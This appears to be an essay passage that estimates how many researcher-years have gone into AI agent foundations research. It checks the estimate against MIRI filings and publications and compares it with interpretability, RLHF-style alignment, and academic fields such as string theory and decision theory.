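The filings are most useful for MIRI's early years. ProPublica shows total pay of $201,200 in 2010, all of it to executives. The calculation that gives MIRI 240 researcher-years requires ten full-time researchers that year, more than this total could have paid for. In 2013, non-executive staff earned $80,257 in total, enough for about one researcher. Adding half of Yudkowsky's time gives the 1.5 researcher-years already estimated for that year.

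Estimating researcher-years from pay is most misleading for 2024. Garrabrant and Demski together received about $822,000 that year, including about $355,000 in compensation other than ordinary pay, some of which may have been severance. At $180,000 per researcher-year, their total would count as more than four researcher-years, even though both left halfway through the year.

MIRI's spending after they left doesn't count either. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, describes its research as technical work "in service of AI governance goals". MIRI had 28 employees at some point that year and spent about $5 million on research and outreach combined. An estimate of agent foundations researcher-years made by dividing MIRI's budget by a salary would count mostly policy researchers and communications staff.

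More generally, the check supports the estimate of how much research MIRI did, but not the estimate of how much of it was agent foundations. Estimating that share requires knowing what each person was working on.

### Checking the total against publications

The number of publications is another possible check, because papers and posts have topics. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected research preprints and posts from the Alignment Forum. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that articles on similar subjects would have similar numbers, then sorted the articles into five groups with an algorithm. They named the groups afterwards, partly based on who had written the most in each.

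They called one group of 988 articles "alignment foundations". It is broader than agent foundations, since it includes any attempt to put alignment on a firmer conceptual footing, but the two overlap a lot. Its five most prolific authors are Stuart Armstrong, Garrabrant, Demski, John Wentworth and the pseudonymous "Diffractor".

By mid-2022, when this analysis appeared, the middle count had reached about 59 researcher-years. That works out to 17 articles per researcher-year, or one every three weeks.

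The estimate of 59 researcher-years seems plausible given how much two of the researchers wrote. Garrabrant had 95 articles in the group after about six and a half years at MIRI, or 15 a year. Demski had 94 after about five years, or 19 a year. If everyone wrote at one of these rates, the 988 articles would have taken between 52 and 68 researcher-years.

This close agreement is mostly luck, because the result depends almost entirely on whose writing rate one takes as typical. Armstrong had 154 articles in the group, and he has 4 researcher-years in the middle count, so he wrote about 38 articles per researcher-year. At that rate, the whole collection would represent only 26 researcher-years.

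Publications are a weak proxy for time. An article can record an afternoon's thought about a decision problem, while *Logical Induction* took several people many months. MIRI's undisclosed research took about 36 researcher-years between 2017 and 2020 and produced very few articles. Publishing habits also change. The annual number of articles that Kirchner and colleagues found across the whole field rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, partly because the Alignment Forum only opened in 2018. MIRI's agent foundations team had about four people for most of that time.

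Counting authors instead of articles does not help much. The five most prolific authors wrote up to 444 of the 988 articles (45%), or fewer if they wrote some together. Across the whole field, most researchers had published fewer than five articles. A list of everyone who ever wrote about agent foundations would therefore consist mostly of people who spent a few weeks on it. A list of only the recognised specialists would leave out too many people. Rice, for example, names only Yudkowsky, Garrabrant and Demski under embedded agency.

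Searching for the phrase "agent foundations" is no better, because it hardly appears in preprints before 2024. By then, people had already spent more than 80 researcher-years on the field.

Publication counts are some evidence against a much larger total. If the total by mid-2022 were 300 researcher-years, researchers would have averaged about three articles a year, even though short forum posts were normal and the best-known researchers were publishing 15 or more. That is possible, since many researchers publish little, but it would require a large group of full-time researchers whom nobody seems to have noticed.

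### Which errors matter most

More detail about individuals, such as when someone was hired or whether they worked four days a week or five, usually makes little difference to an estimate like this, because errors about individuals tend to cancel out.

Suppose that ten people each did ten researcher-years of work, for a total of 100, and that an estimate is off by 20% for each of them. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the typical error in the total is

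$$\sqrt{10} \times 2 \approx 6.3 \text{ researcher-years,}$$

or about 6%. Now suppose that there are eight other people who worked for three years on a related subject, and that it is unclear whether they belong in the field. Including them adds

$$8 \times 3 = 24 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

The decision about scope, whether to count the eight people, affects the total nearly four times as much as all ten errors about individuals. Better records would not reduce this uncertainty, because people who knew exactly what the eight did every day could still disagree about whether to count them.

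Errors do not cancel if they have a common cause. If all ten people in the example worked 20% less than the estimate assumes, the total would be 20 researcher-years too high rather than 6. This could happen here because the estimate treats most researchers as full-time. People on short grants probably spend some time every year applying for the next one, as Demski did in 2024. If researchers in general spent 80% of their time on research, the middle total would fall from 136 to 109.

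MIRI's yearly figures also share errors. If Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent part of 2018 to 2020 on something else, the estimates are too high for several years in a row, and those errors add up in the total instead of canceling out.

The next table ranks the main sources of uncertainty by how far each could move a total.

| Source of uncertainty | Counts affected | Difference between low and high (researcher-years) |
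|---|---|---:|
| Academic work: 1% or 10% relevant | Wide | 138 |
| Whether successor programmes belong | Narrow or middle | 70 |
| Who at MIRI worked on agent foundations | All | 44 |
| Amount of short-term and unpaid work | Wide | 38 |
| "Full-time" researchers: 80% or 100% research | All | 27 (middle count) |
| MIRI's other research: a tenth or two-thirds relevant | Wide | 27 |
| Number of small grant-funded projects | Middle and wide | 24 |
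| Relevant share of the Center on Long-Term Risk | All | 20 |
| Dovetail's staffing | Middle and wide | 8 |

The top two are mostly questions of definition. Someone could settle the third in an afternoon by asking a few former MIRI employees. It is the most valuable factual question on the list because it affects every count, and MIRI accounts for a third of the middle total.

The narrow count should be the least controversial, but it also depends on scope. Leaving out the Center on Long-Term Risk and Vincent Conitzer's laboratory lowers it from 66 to 48. Moving Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda into it raises it to 84. The agenda has a large effect for a group of two or three people because they have worked on it for ten years.

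### What have people in the field guessed?

Nobody seems to have publicly guessed the cumulative total, but a few people have guessed how many researchers were working in the field at particular times, and their figures can be compared with the estimates for the same years.

Garrabrant gave the most useful guess in a 2021 public exchange with Wentworth about how much MIRI's slow progress should discourage others. He estimated that MIRI had averaged about four agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, counting only people whose work was public enough for outsiders to notice a lack of results.

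Four people over ten years would be 40 researcher-years, which is close to the central estimate of about 33 for MIRI from 2012 to 2021, given how rough both numbers are. Garrabrant counted people, so 40 would be too high if some worked part-time, but the count also excludes anyone who worked in private. The agreement between the two numbers makes the high estimate for MIRI look less likely, unless much of the private work was agent foundations.

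*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview, gives a guess for part of the middle count. Wentworth's line of research is selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agents that processes such as evolution or training tend to produce. The overview puts about two FTEs on this work and gives a start date of around August 2019. Two full-time researchers from then until the end of 2022 would make nearly 7 researcher-years, compared with 3 in the estimate here.

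Part of the difference is probably real, since Wentworth may have started before 2020 and had collaborators before David Lorell. But two FTEs may have been the size of the effort in 2022. If so, multiplying that by the years since the listed start date would repeat the mistake of counting ten researchers at MIRI in 2000. Accepting the higher figure would add about 4 researcher-years, or 3%, to the middle total.

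McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives 8 FTEs for 2025. The middle count is higher, at about 18, mainly because McAleese left out most independent researchers.

Estimates differ much more when people do not share a definition, as a dispute from June 2026 shows. The forum post *PSA* argued that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It listed the Alignment Research Center, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working independently. A commenter replied that the true number was probably a few hundred. That count included research on interpretability, on supervising models that are hard for people to check, and on how present-day models generalise from their training. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether work on current models counts as direct work on aligning much more capable ones, and very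 little about who was doing what.

*PSA* lists agent foundations work at Google DeepMind, but this estimate includes only the DeepMind researchers who study causal models of agents, and it counts them at a discount and only in the wide total. If other people at the company work on the core problems, the narrow and middle totals are too low. Three people working for three years would add 9 researcher-years, which would raise the narrow total by 14% but the middle total only slightly.

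## How does the total compare with interpretability and RLHF-style alignment?

By the end of 2025, people had probably put about 600 researcher-years into interpretability, roughly five times the middle count of 119 for agent foundations. RLHF-style alignment received at least 1,500 from 2023 through 2025 alone.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. "RLHF-style alignment" also covers newer methods in which another AI supplies the feedback. Both RLHF-style alignment and interpretability deal with neural networks that companies have already built, whereas most work on agent foundations doesn't use neural networks.

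The 600 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the figure for RLHF is rougher still.

### Staffing in 2025

McAleese's 2025 spreadsheet labels ten organisations "interpretability". Together they have 122 FTEs, about 15 times the 8 for agent foundations.

Anthropic accounts for 40 of the 122 FTEs, or about a third. McAleese puts all 40 under interpretability, but Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, only one of which is the interpretability team. Others work on Claude's character, test for dangerous abilities, and enforce the company's rules for users. Without Anthropic, the category has 82 FTEs. McAleese also undercounts interpretability elsewhere by listing all 45 FTEs at Google DeepMind and OpenAI under other categories, although both companies have interpretability teams.

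Arb Research's figures are much higher. Its 2025 review has 14 entries on interpretability, whose estimates total 384 to 934 FTEs, but that sum counts many people more than once. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, appears in five of the entries. Two entries, "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability", list the same ten people and give the same estimate, 30 to 60 FTEs. The ten include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to be a full-time interpretability researcher.

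If the average person appears in two entries, the true range is about 190 to 470. Well-known researchers probably appear more often than others, so two may be too high an average. For the end of 2025, 250 FTEs seems a reasonable estimate, with a low estimate of 122 and a high of 450.

People working on RLHF-style alignment are harder to count because most belong to companies' post-training teams, which turn a raw language model into a usable product. McAleese has no category for them. Arb Research estimates that there are more than 500 "in some sense". The previous edition of its review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, gave "1000+", and the 2023 edition about 1,000.

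These figures are good evidence that hundreds of people do this work, perhaps a thousand or two, but they don't show whether the number rose or fell. Taken literally, they mean that the field may have lost half its staff in a year when AI companies were expanding quickly, which is very hard to believe. Both estimates are lower bounds, so a field of 1,200 people would fit either one. The reviewers also changed their categories in 2025 and gave some related work its own entries, such as the 50 to 150 FTEs who produce artificial training data for alignment. Even so, going from 1,000 to 500 in a year with no sign of layoffs means that the reviewers were guessing at the order of magnitude.

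| Field | Counted by organisation | Counted by research agenda | Used here |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent foundations (middle count) | 8 | 6–33 | 18 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 384–934 | 250 |
| RLHF-style alignment | no category | more than 500 | 500–1,000 |

### What the companies have disclosed

The companies could settle most of this themselves, but they have disclosed very little.

OpenAI has come closest. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an update from the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, Zico Kolter described several groups there. One works on guardrails and evaluations, one on the company's framework for severe risks, one on training models to follow human values, and one on the written specification of how models should behave. Others carry out investigations. Only some of the 200 people do RLHF-style alignment, and the update doesn't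 give a figure for each group. McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 15 technical safety staff in 2025. Growth and different definitions explain some of the gap, but its size suggests he missed a lot of people.

Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so 5% would be 150 people, which is compatible with 200 a year later.

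Team names don't reliably show who does alignment research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes that team's job as promoting the company's stated mission. Its seven employees moved to other teams in early 2026. Later that year, according to The Next Web, OpenAI merged its safety organisation into its research organisation. The merger will make future counts harder.

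A team member estimated that Google DeepMind's main team on existential risk had 30 to 50 people in 2024, depending on who counts as a member. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team's work since then but doesn't give its size. It reports that work on severe risks, most of which the team once did itself, now involves "a huge number of teams across Google". The team has also advised on more than 70 outside projects in two years, and no headcount includes the time its members spent advising.

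Anthropic describes interpretability as one of its core research bets and was hiring for the team, but it does not seem to have published the team's size. This is unfortunate because Anthropic is the largest entry in McAleese's category.

### From staff to researcher-years

Present staffing exaggerates how much more work the larger fields have received, because a field that has grown quickly has little history behind its current size. Suppose that a field has *S* people now and has always grown by a fraction *g* each year. Then it had $S(1+g)^{-t}$ people *t* years ago, and adding up its whole past gives

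$$\int_0^\infty S(1+g)^{-t}\,dt = \frac{S}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ researcher-years.}$$

A field that has doubled every year and now has 100 people has spent about 144 researcher-years, half of them in the past year. More generally, if a field grows by a fraction $g$ each year, the last $n$ years account for $1-(1+g)^{-n}$ of the total.

McAleese estimates that technical AI safety as a whole had about 600 FTEs in 2025 and had grown by 21% a year. That makes

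$$\frac{600}{\ln(1.21)} \approx 3{,}100 \text{ researcher-years,}$$

with 44% of them in the last three years. His growth rate is probably too low, because his method makes the field's past look bigger than it was. His two headcounts of about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year instead. The total is then about 2,600 researcher-years, half of them in the last three years. The work done on agent foundations by then is equivalent to about 4% of the higher total or 5% of the lower one.

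The formula would be badly wrong for agent foundations. By the narrow count, the field has stayed at about five researchers since 2017. With five people and 21% growth, the formula gives 26 researcher-years, less than half of the roughly 61 worked by the end of 2025. The middle count has grown, but unevenly.

Interpretability fits the formula better, though its growth rate is uncertain. In the 2023 Shallow Review, the interpretability entries with estimates add up to about 123 FTEs. Reaching 250 two years later would take growth of 43% a year. The raw sums for 2025 imply much faster growth, but Arb Research says of its longer 2025 list that "we looked harder and the field has grown", and nobody knows how much of the increase came from looking harder. In McAleese's table, the organisations labelled interpretability that existed in 2021 now have 40 FTEs and those that existed in 2024 have 122,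 which implies growth of 45% a year. Google DeepMind's safety team grew at nearly 40%.

The next table therefore uses 50% as its central rate, with a slower and a faster alternative. It gives researcher-years on interpretability up to the end of 2025.

| Staff at the end of 2025 | 25% growth | 50% growth | 75% growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 122 | 547 | 301 | 218 |
| 250 | 1,120 | 617 | 447 |
| 450 | 2,017 | 1,110 | 804 |

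Slower growth gives a larger total because it implies that more people were working in the field earlier. This also makes the 25% column hard to trust. With 250 people today, it implies that 14 people were working on interpretability at the end of 2012, when almost no one was yet studying the inside of neural networks for the sake of alignment. The other two columns are more plausible and range from about 220 to 1,110 researcher-years.

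Even the lowest figure in the table is nearly twice the middle count for agent foundations. But the gap in total researcher-years is much smaller than the gap in current staffing. Interpretability had about 14 times as many people as agent foundations in 2025, but only about five times as many cumulative researcher-years. Using the narrow count for agent foundations, interpretability had about 50 times as many people and ten times as many researcher-years.

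There is no good headcount of interpretability researchers for 2026. If staffing stayed at 250 all year, interpretability's total at the end of 2026 would be about 870 researcher-years. If staffing grew by another 50%, the total would be about 925. Agent foundations will have reached 136 researcher-years by then.

Researchers spent about as much time on sparse autoencoders in 2025 as they had spent on all the core problems of agent foundations since 2000. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into separate features that people may be able to recognise. Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 FTEs worked on this family of methods in 2025. Shah and Farquhar report that their team tried sparse autoencoders on a variety of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Others still think the methods are promising.

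### When the other fields overtook agent foundations

The same growth curves give rough dates. The next table shows cumulative researcher-years, assuming that interpretability had 250 people at the end of 2025.

| By the end of | Agent foundations, narrow | Agent foundations, middle | Interpretability, 50% growth | Interpretability, 75% growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 17 | 19 | 16 | 3 |
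| 2020 | 38 | 48 | 81 | 27 |
| 2023 | 52 | 83 | 274 | 146 |
| 2025 | 61 | 119 | 617 | 447 |

At 50% growth, interpretability overtook the middle count in yearly effort in 2017 and in cumulative effort in 2018. At 75%, the dates are 2020 and 2022.

Both pairs of dates rely on projecting a smooth curve back to a time when the field had only a handful of people, so a few more or fewer hires could move the yearly date a good deal. A late estimate can start from 2021, when Anthropic, the oldest organisation that McAleese labels as interpretability, opened. Even if nobody worked on interpretability before then, and staffing rose in a straight line to just 122 at the end of 2025, interpretability would have passed agent foundations in yearly effort in 2021 and in cumulative effort in 2023. The true dates are probably between these cases, around 2019 for yearly effort and a year or two later for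 cumulative effort.

RLHF-style alignment must have passed agent foundations in total researcher-years by 2023 at the latest. Agent foundations had received about 70 researcher-years by the start of that year. Even starting from zero, 500 people working on RLHF-style alignment would have matched that in less than two months.

The actual date is almost certainly earlier, but without headcounts we can't tell by how much. If the field had 500 people at the end of 2023 and had doubled every year until then, it overtook agent foundations in yearly effort in 2018 and in cumulative effort in 2019. If it had tripled every year, those dates would be 2020 and early 2022. Faster growth is plausible because companies hired many people to train chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

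RLHF-style alignment took between 1,500 and 3,000 researcher-years from 2023 to 2025, at 500 to 1,000 FTEs a year. Working full-time, 500 researchers would match the middle estimate of the total for agent foundations in a little over three months.

Defenders of agent foundations sometimes argue that the field has produced little because hardly anyone has worked on it. The field has plainly had few researchers compared with interpretability today. But until about 2019 agent foundations was probably the larger of the two in yearly effort, and for some years after MIRI's first research agenda it was well ahead. A shortage of people can therefore explain a difference in what the two fields have achieved by now, but not a difference in what they had achieved by 2018 or so.

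### Is the comparison fair?

The most serious objection is that companies would use RLHF even if they had no interest in existential risk, since a model that ignores instructions or insults its users is hard to sell. The 2024 Shallow Review calls this work a "non-agenda", and its reviewers supplied their own theory of how it might prevent a catastrophe because they had not found one stated by the people doing the work.

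If RLHF work had to pass the same test of motive as the narrow and middle counts, most post-training staff would probably be excluded. If only a tenth of RLHF work qualified, it would amount to 50 to 100 FTEs a year, roughly three to six times the current staffing of agent foundations, and 150 to 300 researcher-years from 2023 to 2025. The cumulative totals for the two fields would be equal if the qualifying share were between 4% and 8%. Nobody has measured that share, so it is uncertain which field has received more alignment-motivated work. I would guess that the share is higher than 8%, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ people who train models and worry about catastrophe.

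Some work that improves a product should still be counted, though, because it is done for the sake of alignment. Shah and Farquhar say that their team used to avoid work on the day-to-day behaviour of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. The team now works on Gemini's post-training. They expect current models to resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress in aligning today's models has a good chance of carrying over. They also want to be prepared in case near-future Gemini models do that research.

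Safety and product work are also becoming harder to separate in interpretability. Google DeepMind set up an applied interpretability subteam to make its models safer in production, and its researchers have helped to build probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to catch misuse of Gemini. Counting only work with no commercial use would exclude some of the most practical safety research, and would favour agent foundations merely because nobody has found a commercial use for it.

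The comparison is also uneven because interpretability is defined more loosely than agent foundations. Arb Research's 14 entries include methods for detecting lies, tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and comparing human learning with machine learning. The middle count for agent foundations is much stricter, and leaves out even Google DeepMind's work on causal models of agents. That work continues, and Shah and Farquhar report a proof that generally competent agents must learn models of the world, a result that sounds a lot like agent foundations. Using the wide count of 224 for agent foundations makes the comparison more even, and interpretability's total at the end of 2026 is then about four times as large, instead of six or seven.

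Interpretability needs engineers as well as scientists. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how researchers first applied one method to a small network in 2023, then to a model several orders of magnitude larger in 2024, where they found tens of millions of features. Much of the difficulty was in getting the method to run at that size. Time spent on such problems still counts as research time, but it is unlike the time that Garrabrant or Kosoy spends on a proof.

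If half of the people in interpretability are engineers, the scientists contributed about 310 researcher-years by the end of 2025, still more than twice the middle count for agent foundations. But the companies don't separate scientists from engineers so neatly. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, advertise a single role of "member of technical staff", and say that some hires will be more like engineers and others more like scientists. The distinction also favours agent foundations less than it seems to, because the estimate for MIRI already leaves out most of the engineers it hired after 2017. Counting them would bring agent foundations closer to interpretability.

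Researcher-years also don't measure computing power, which agent foundations barely uses. Google DeepMind told applicants in February 2025 that its safety team had "substantial amounts of compute" and that people were by far its scarcest resource. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligent AI. The 2023 Shallow Review guessed that this was worth about $100 million and that the team had 30 people. Even if OpenAI delivered only half, that computing power would have cost more than MIRI's total spending from 2013 to 2023.

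## How does the total compare with academic fields of similar ambition?

The middle count of 136 researcher-years is small by academic standards. Mathematicians probably spent about 500 on classifying the finite simple groups, philosophers have spent perhaps 1,300 on decision theory since 1969, and physicists have spent tens of thousands on string theory. But the founders of computability theory seem to have worked out what it means to compute something in only about 15 researcher-years.

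Good comparisons are hard to find. The closest are with other theoretical fields where people spent years trying to settle basic concepts with little experimental evidence.

Nobody seems to have published a total of researcher-years for any of these fields. The estimates in the table come from names, publications, conference attendance and a survey, as explained below.

| Field | People | Years | Researcher-years | What they achieved | Quality of the evidence |
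|---|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| Computability theory | 6 | 1931–1936 | 15 | An exact definition of computation | Names are well known, time is a guess |
| Agent foundations (middle count) | about 18 in 2025 | 2000–2026 | 136 | Partial results, no general theory | Fair |
| Mathematical logic, founding period | 3–10 FTEs | 1879–1936 | 230 | Modern logic and its main limits | Poor |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 100 or more | 1950–early 1980s | 500 | A proof, with a gap closed in 2004 | Good for people, poor for time |
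| Decision theory in philosophy | about 200 | 1969–2026 | 1,300 | Rival theories, no consensus | Good for 2020, poor for other years |
| Loop quantum gravity | about 200 | 1987–2026 | 3,700 | A candidate theory, untested | Fair |
| String theory | about 2,000 | 1984–2026 | 45,000 | Many useful tools, no confirmed theory | Poor |

### Computability and the founding of logic

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, somebody first had to say exactly what a procedure is. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both did this in 1936, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent.

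Church worked on the problem at Princeton from about 1931 with two students, Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser. Turing took about a year at Cambridge. Kurt Gödel and Emil Post also made important contributions, which might have taken a year each. That gives

$$(3 \times 5) + (3 \times 1) = 18 \text{ researcher-years,}$$

or about 15 after a deduction for Church's teaching. The names are in any history of the subject, but the time is guesswork.

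This is the most encouraging comparison for agent foundations. A handful of people took a vague idea that everyone used and gave it a definition that has hardly needed changing since. Agent foundations researchers hope to do roughly the same for the idea of an agent. A critic could reply that agent foundations has already had more than four times as much work, even by the narrow count of 66 researcher-years, without producing a comparable result.

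Both sides should be careful, because Church and Turing had a precise question to answer and half a century of logic to build on. If one starts with Gottlob Frege's first system of modern logic in 1879, the total is much higher. Suppose that the equivalent of three people worked full-time on the foundations of logic until 1928, and ten from then until 1936, when logicians founded their own society and journal:

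$$(49 \times 3) + (8 \times 10) = 227 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

The ten FTEs are based on 15 to 20 well-known logicians, in cities such as Göttingen, Vienna, Warsaw and Princeton, who spent about half their time on the subject. Adding lesser-known people could easily double the total. A better estimate could start from the long bibliography of symbolic logic that Church published in 1936.

The figure of 15 and the narrow count both leave out intellectual ancestors, so comparing those two is fairer. If we use 230 for logic, the total for agent foundations should also include some of the work on probability and decision theory that it draws on.

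### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and mathematicians can build every finite group out of simple groups, much as they can build whole numbers out of primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which fall into three kinds of infinite family and 26 exceptions.

The evidence on who did the work is unusually good. According to Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics*, the original proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, nearly all written between 1950 and the early 1980s. *Scientific American* gives almost the same figures, but probably not independently, because one of the mathematicians it interviewed helped compile them.

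If 100 people each spent ten years on the classification at half time, that makes

$$100 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 500 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

As a rough check, the articles average about 25 pages, and if each took a year of full-time work, they would also total 500 researcher-years. The true figure could be much higher. Plus' *Rewriting enormous theorem* refers to "hundreds of mathematicians" over fifty years, and 300 people would make 1,500 researcher-years on the same assumptions. Counting authors also leaves out people whose attempts failed and were never published.

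Remmert and Waldecker face the same problems of scope that make agent foundations hard to count. They ask whether to count a result that someone proved out of general interest, without the classification in mind. The dates are just as uncertain, since one could argue for a few years in the late 1960s and 1970s, or for 114 years, starting when Otto Hölder called for a survey of the simple groups in 1892. They also found many relevant publications by Soviet mathematicians, who seem to have had little contact with the Western group.

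Spread over about 30 years, 500 researcher-years is an average of 17 FTEs, almost exactly the size of agent foundations today on the middle count. So a group this size can finish an enormous project if it keeps going for three decades and the problem is the right kind.

Agent foundations is probably not the right kind of problem. Group theorists could not state the full theorem in advance, because they kept discovering new groups, but they knew what a simple group was and could check whether a proof was correct. In agent foundations, much of the difficulty is working out what a solution would look like.

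The history of the classification before 1972 is more relevant. That year, Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan that divided the remaining work into cases. People who were there told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan looked good but completely unrealistic, yet by 1976 some of the leading contributors thought the work was nearly done. Mathematicians had spent about 340 researcher-years before anyone had an overall plan if effort was constant from 1950 to 1982, or about 240 if it grew steadily from zero. Either figure is well above the middle total for agent foundations. The lack of an agreed strategy after 136 researcher-years is therefore not very strong evidence that a field is hopeless, although the group theorists had already proved some major theorems by then.

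Comparing spending would be misleading. Jon Alperin, one of the contributors, guessed in 1982 that the amount involved was "a few million dollars maybe". At the rate of inflation that Remmert and Waldecker use for a 1976 conference, $3 million then would be about $17 million now, far less than the $43.6 million that MIRI spent from 2013 to 2023. But Alperin was presumably thinking of grants and conferences. Universities paid most of the mathematicians' salaries, whereas MIRI had to pay for nearly everything itself.

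### Quantum gravity

Physicists have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. String theorists model particles as tiny vibrating strings, and most of them want to explain the other forces as well. Researchers in loop quantum gravity have a narrower aim and start from Einstein's theory of gravity. Both groups have had to work almost entirely without experiments, and in that important respect quantum gravity is the closest match to agent foundations.

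Loop quantum gravity is easier to count. Rovelli (2010), in *Loop quantum gravity*, dates the field to 1986 and 1987 and reports about forty research groups worldwide. If each group had five people, the field would have about 200 researchers, which is close to the 190 participants at its main conference in 2015 (*Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno*, 2016, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons).

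*Subjectifying objectivity* (Gilbert and Loveridge, 2020) estimates that string theorists outnumber loop quantum gravity researchers by about ten to one, which would make 2,000 string theorists. Fewer people attend the annual Strings conference. *Sociology of Physics*, an internet forum thread, lists between 265 and 450 registrations in various years from 2003 to 2012. In 2023, about 200 people attended in person and 1,400 online, according to Perimeter Institute's *Perimeter hosts Strings 2023 spotlighting new directions and uniting a community*. These figures leave out string theorists who didn't attend and include online viewers from outside the field, so 2,000 is plausible but far from certain.

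Turning these people into researcher-years takes two more assumptions. About half of those registered for the 2012 conference were students or postdocs. If they spent 90% of their time on research and the professors spent 40%, the average is about two-thirds. Suppose also that loop quantum gravity grew steadily from nothing in 1987 to 200 people in 2010 and then stayed the same size:

$$\left(23 \times 100 + 16 \times 200\right) \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 3{,}700 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

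If string theory grew from nothing in 1984 to 2,000 people in 2000 and then stopped growing, the total is

$$\left(16 \times 1{,}000 + 26 \times 2{,}000\right) \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 45{,}000 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

There is some evidence that growth did stop, at least in the United States. *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* (2024), a later post on 4gravitons, describes data on permanent jobs in particle theory from 1994 to 2017. String theorists got more than half of those jobs in 1999, but their share began to fall in the mid-2000s.

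The weakest input is the ratio of ten to one. Comparing the largest Strings registration on the forum's list with the 2015 loop conference gives a ratio of 2.4 to one and a total of about 11,000 researcher-years. The definition of string theory matters even more. Many people who go to Strings use string theory's methods to study black holes or ordinary quantum theory. String phenomenologists, who try to derive the particles we observe, have their own conference, which had 130 participants in 2015, fewer than the loop conference. If only string phenomenologists are counted, the two approaches have had about the same amount of work.

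String theorists have solved problems in pure mathematics and learned a good deal about black holes, but they have not settled the theory's foundations. Ooguri (2026), in *Strings 2026 Concluding Remarks*, told the conference that the theory "has not earned tenure yet" and presented 59 open questions collected from colleagues. One contributor, Slava Rychkov, asked what string theory is, axiomatically. Another, Daniel Harlow, thought that progress towards a general formulation that does not rely on approximations had "largely stalled". Rovelli, who helped found loop quantum gravity, wrote that it might be substantially correct or might turn out to be wrong.

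The low estimate of researcher-years spent on string theory is 80 times the middle estimate for agent foundations, yet researchers still can't say what the theory is. More researchers would therefore not necessarily make agent foundations succeed. Gilbert and Loveridge found that quantum gravity research expanded while the prospects for testing it got worse, which shows that a field can grow large without being right. Taste and consensus among colleagues partly replaced experiments. A field's size is therefore poor evidence that its approach is working, and so is the recent growth in agent foundations.

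### Decision theory in philosophy

Academic decision theory overlaps with agent foundations more than any of the other cases, and the wide count already includes a very small fraction of it. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, surveyed 7,685 philosophers in 2020. Of the 1,785 who completed the survey, 48 listed decision theory as an area of specialisation. If they were typical, the whole group contained

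$$7{,}685 \times \frac{48}{1{,}785} \approx 207 \text{ decision theorists.}$$

Few of them can have been working on decision theory full-time. Respondents who named any area named 2.7 on average, and professors also have to teach. With time divided equally between areas, and 40% of working hours spent on research, the figure falls to

$$\frac{207}{2.7} \times 0.4 \approx 31 \text{ FTEs.}$$

That is still about six times the current effort on the core problems of agent foundations. If there have been 31 FTEs since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, the total is about 1,770 researcher-years. If the number grew steadily from zero, the total is half that. The table uses the midpoint of these two figures, rounded to 1,300. This estimate leaves out economists, most students and postdocs, and philosophers who do not publish in English. It could still be too high if decision theorists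 were more willing than their colleagues to answer a survey that asked about Newcomb's problem.

After more than fifty years, specialists still disagree about that problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 73% of the decision theorists would take both boxes and 21% would take one. Among philosophers as a whole, the split was 39% to 31%. The specialists agree with each other more, but only 48 responded, so the 21% is about ten people. Yudkowsky and Soares defend taking one box, which is the minority view among the specialists.

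In those 1,300 researcher-years, philosophers worked out causal and evidential decision theory in detail and proved theorems that agent foundations researchers still use. Most of them also worked on other questions about rational choice. Still, the record in philosophy is discouraging for anyone who expects another 50 researcher-years to make the right decision theory obvious.

### Large engineering projects

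In the discussion of his 2025 analysis, McAleese compared AI safety as a whole with the Human Genome Project, the particle physics laboratory CERN, and ITER, an international fusion experiment. He put the genome project at about 3,000 researchers and concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on major technical problems. The table leaves out his figures because he got them from ChatGPT with web search.

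These projects would be poor comparisons for agent foundations even with better figures. The people who sequenced the human genome knew what they were looking for and could divide up the work. A laboratory with twice as many machines could read about twice as many letters of DNA. The staff of CERN and ITER include many engineers who design, build and run equipment, and one can estimate in advance how many a new machine will need.

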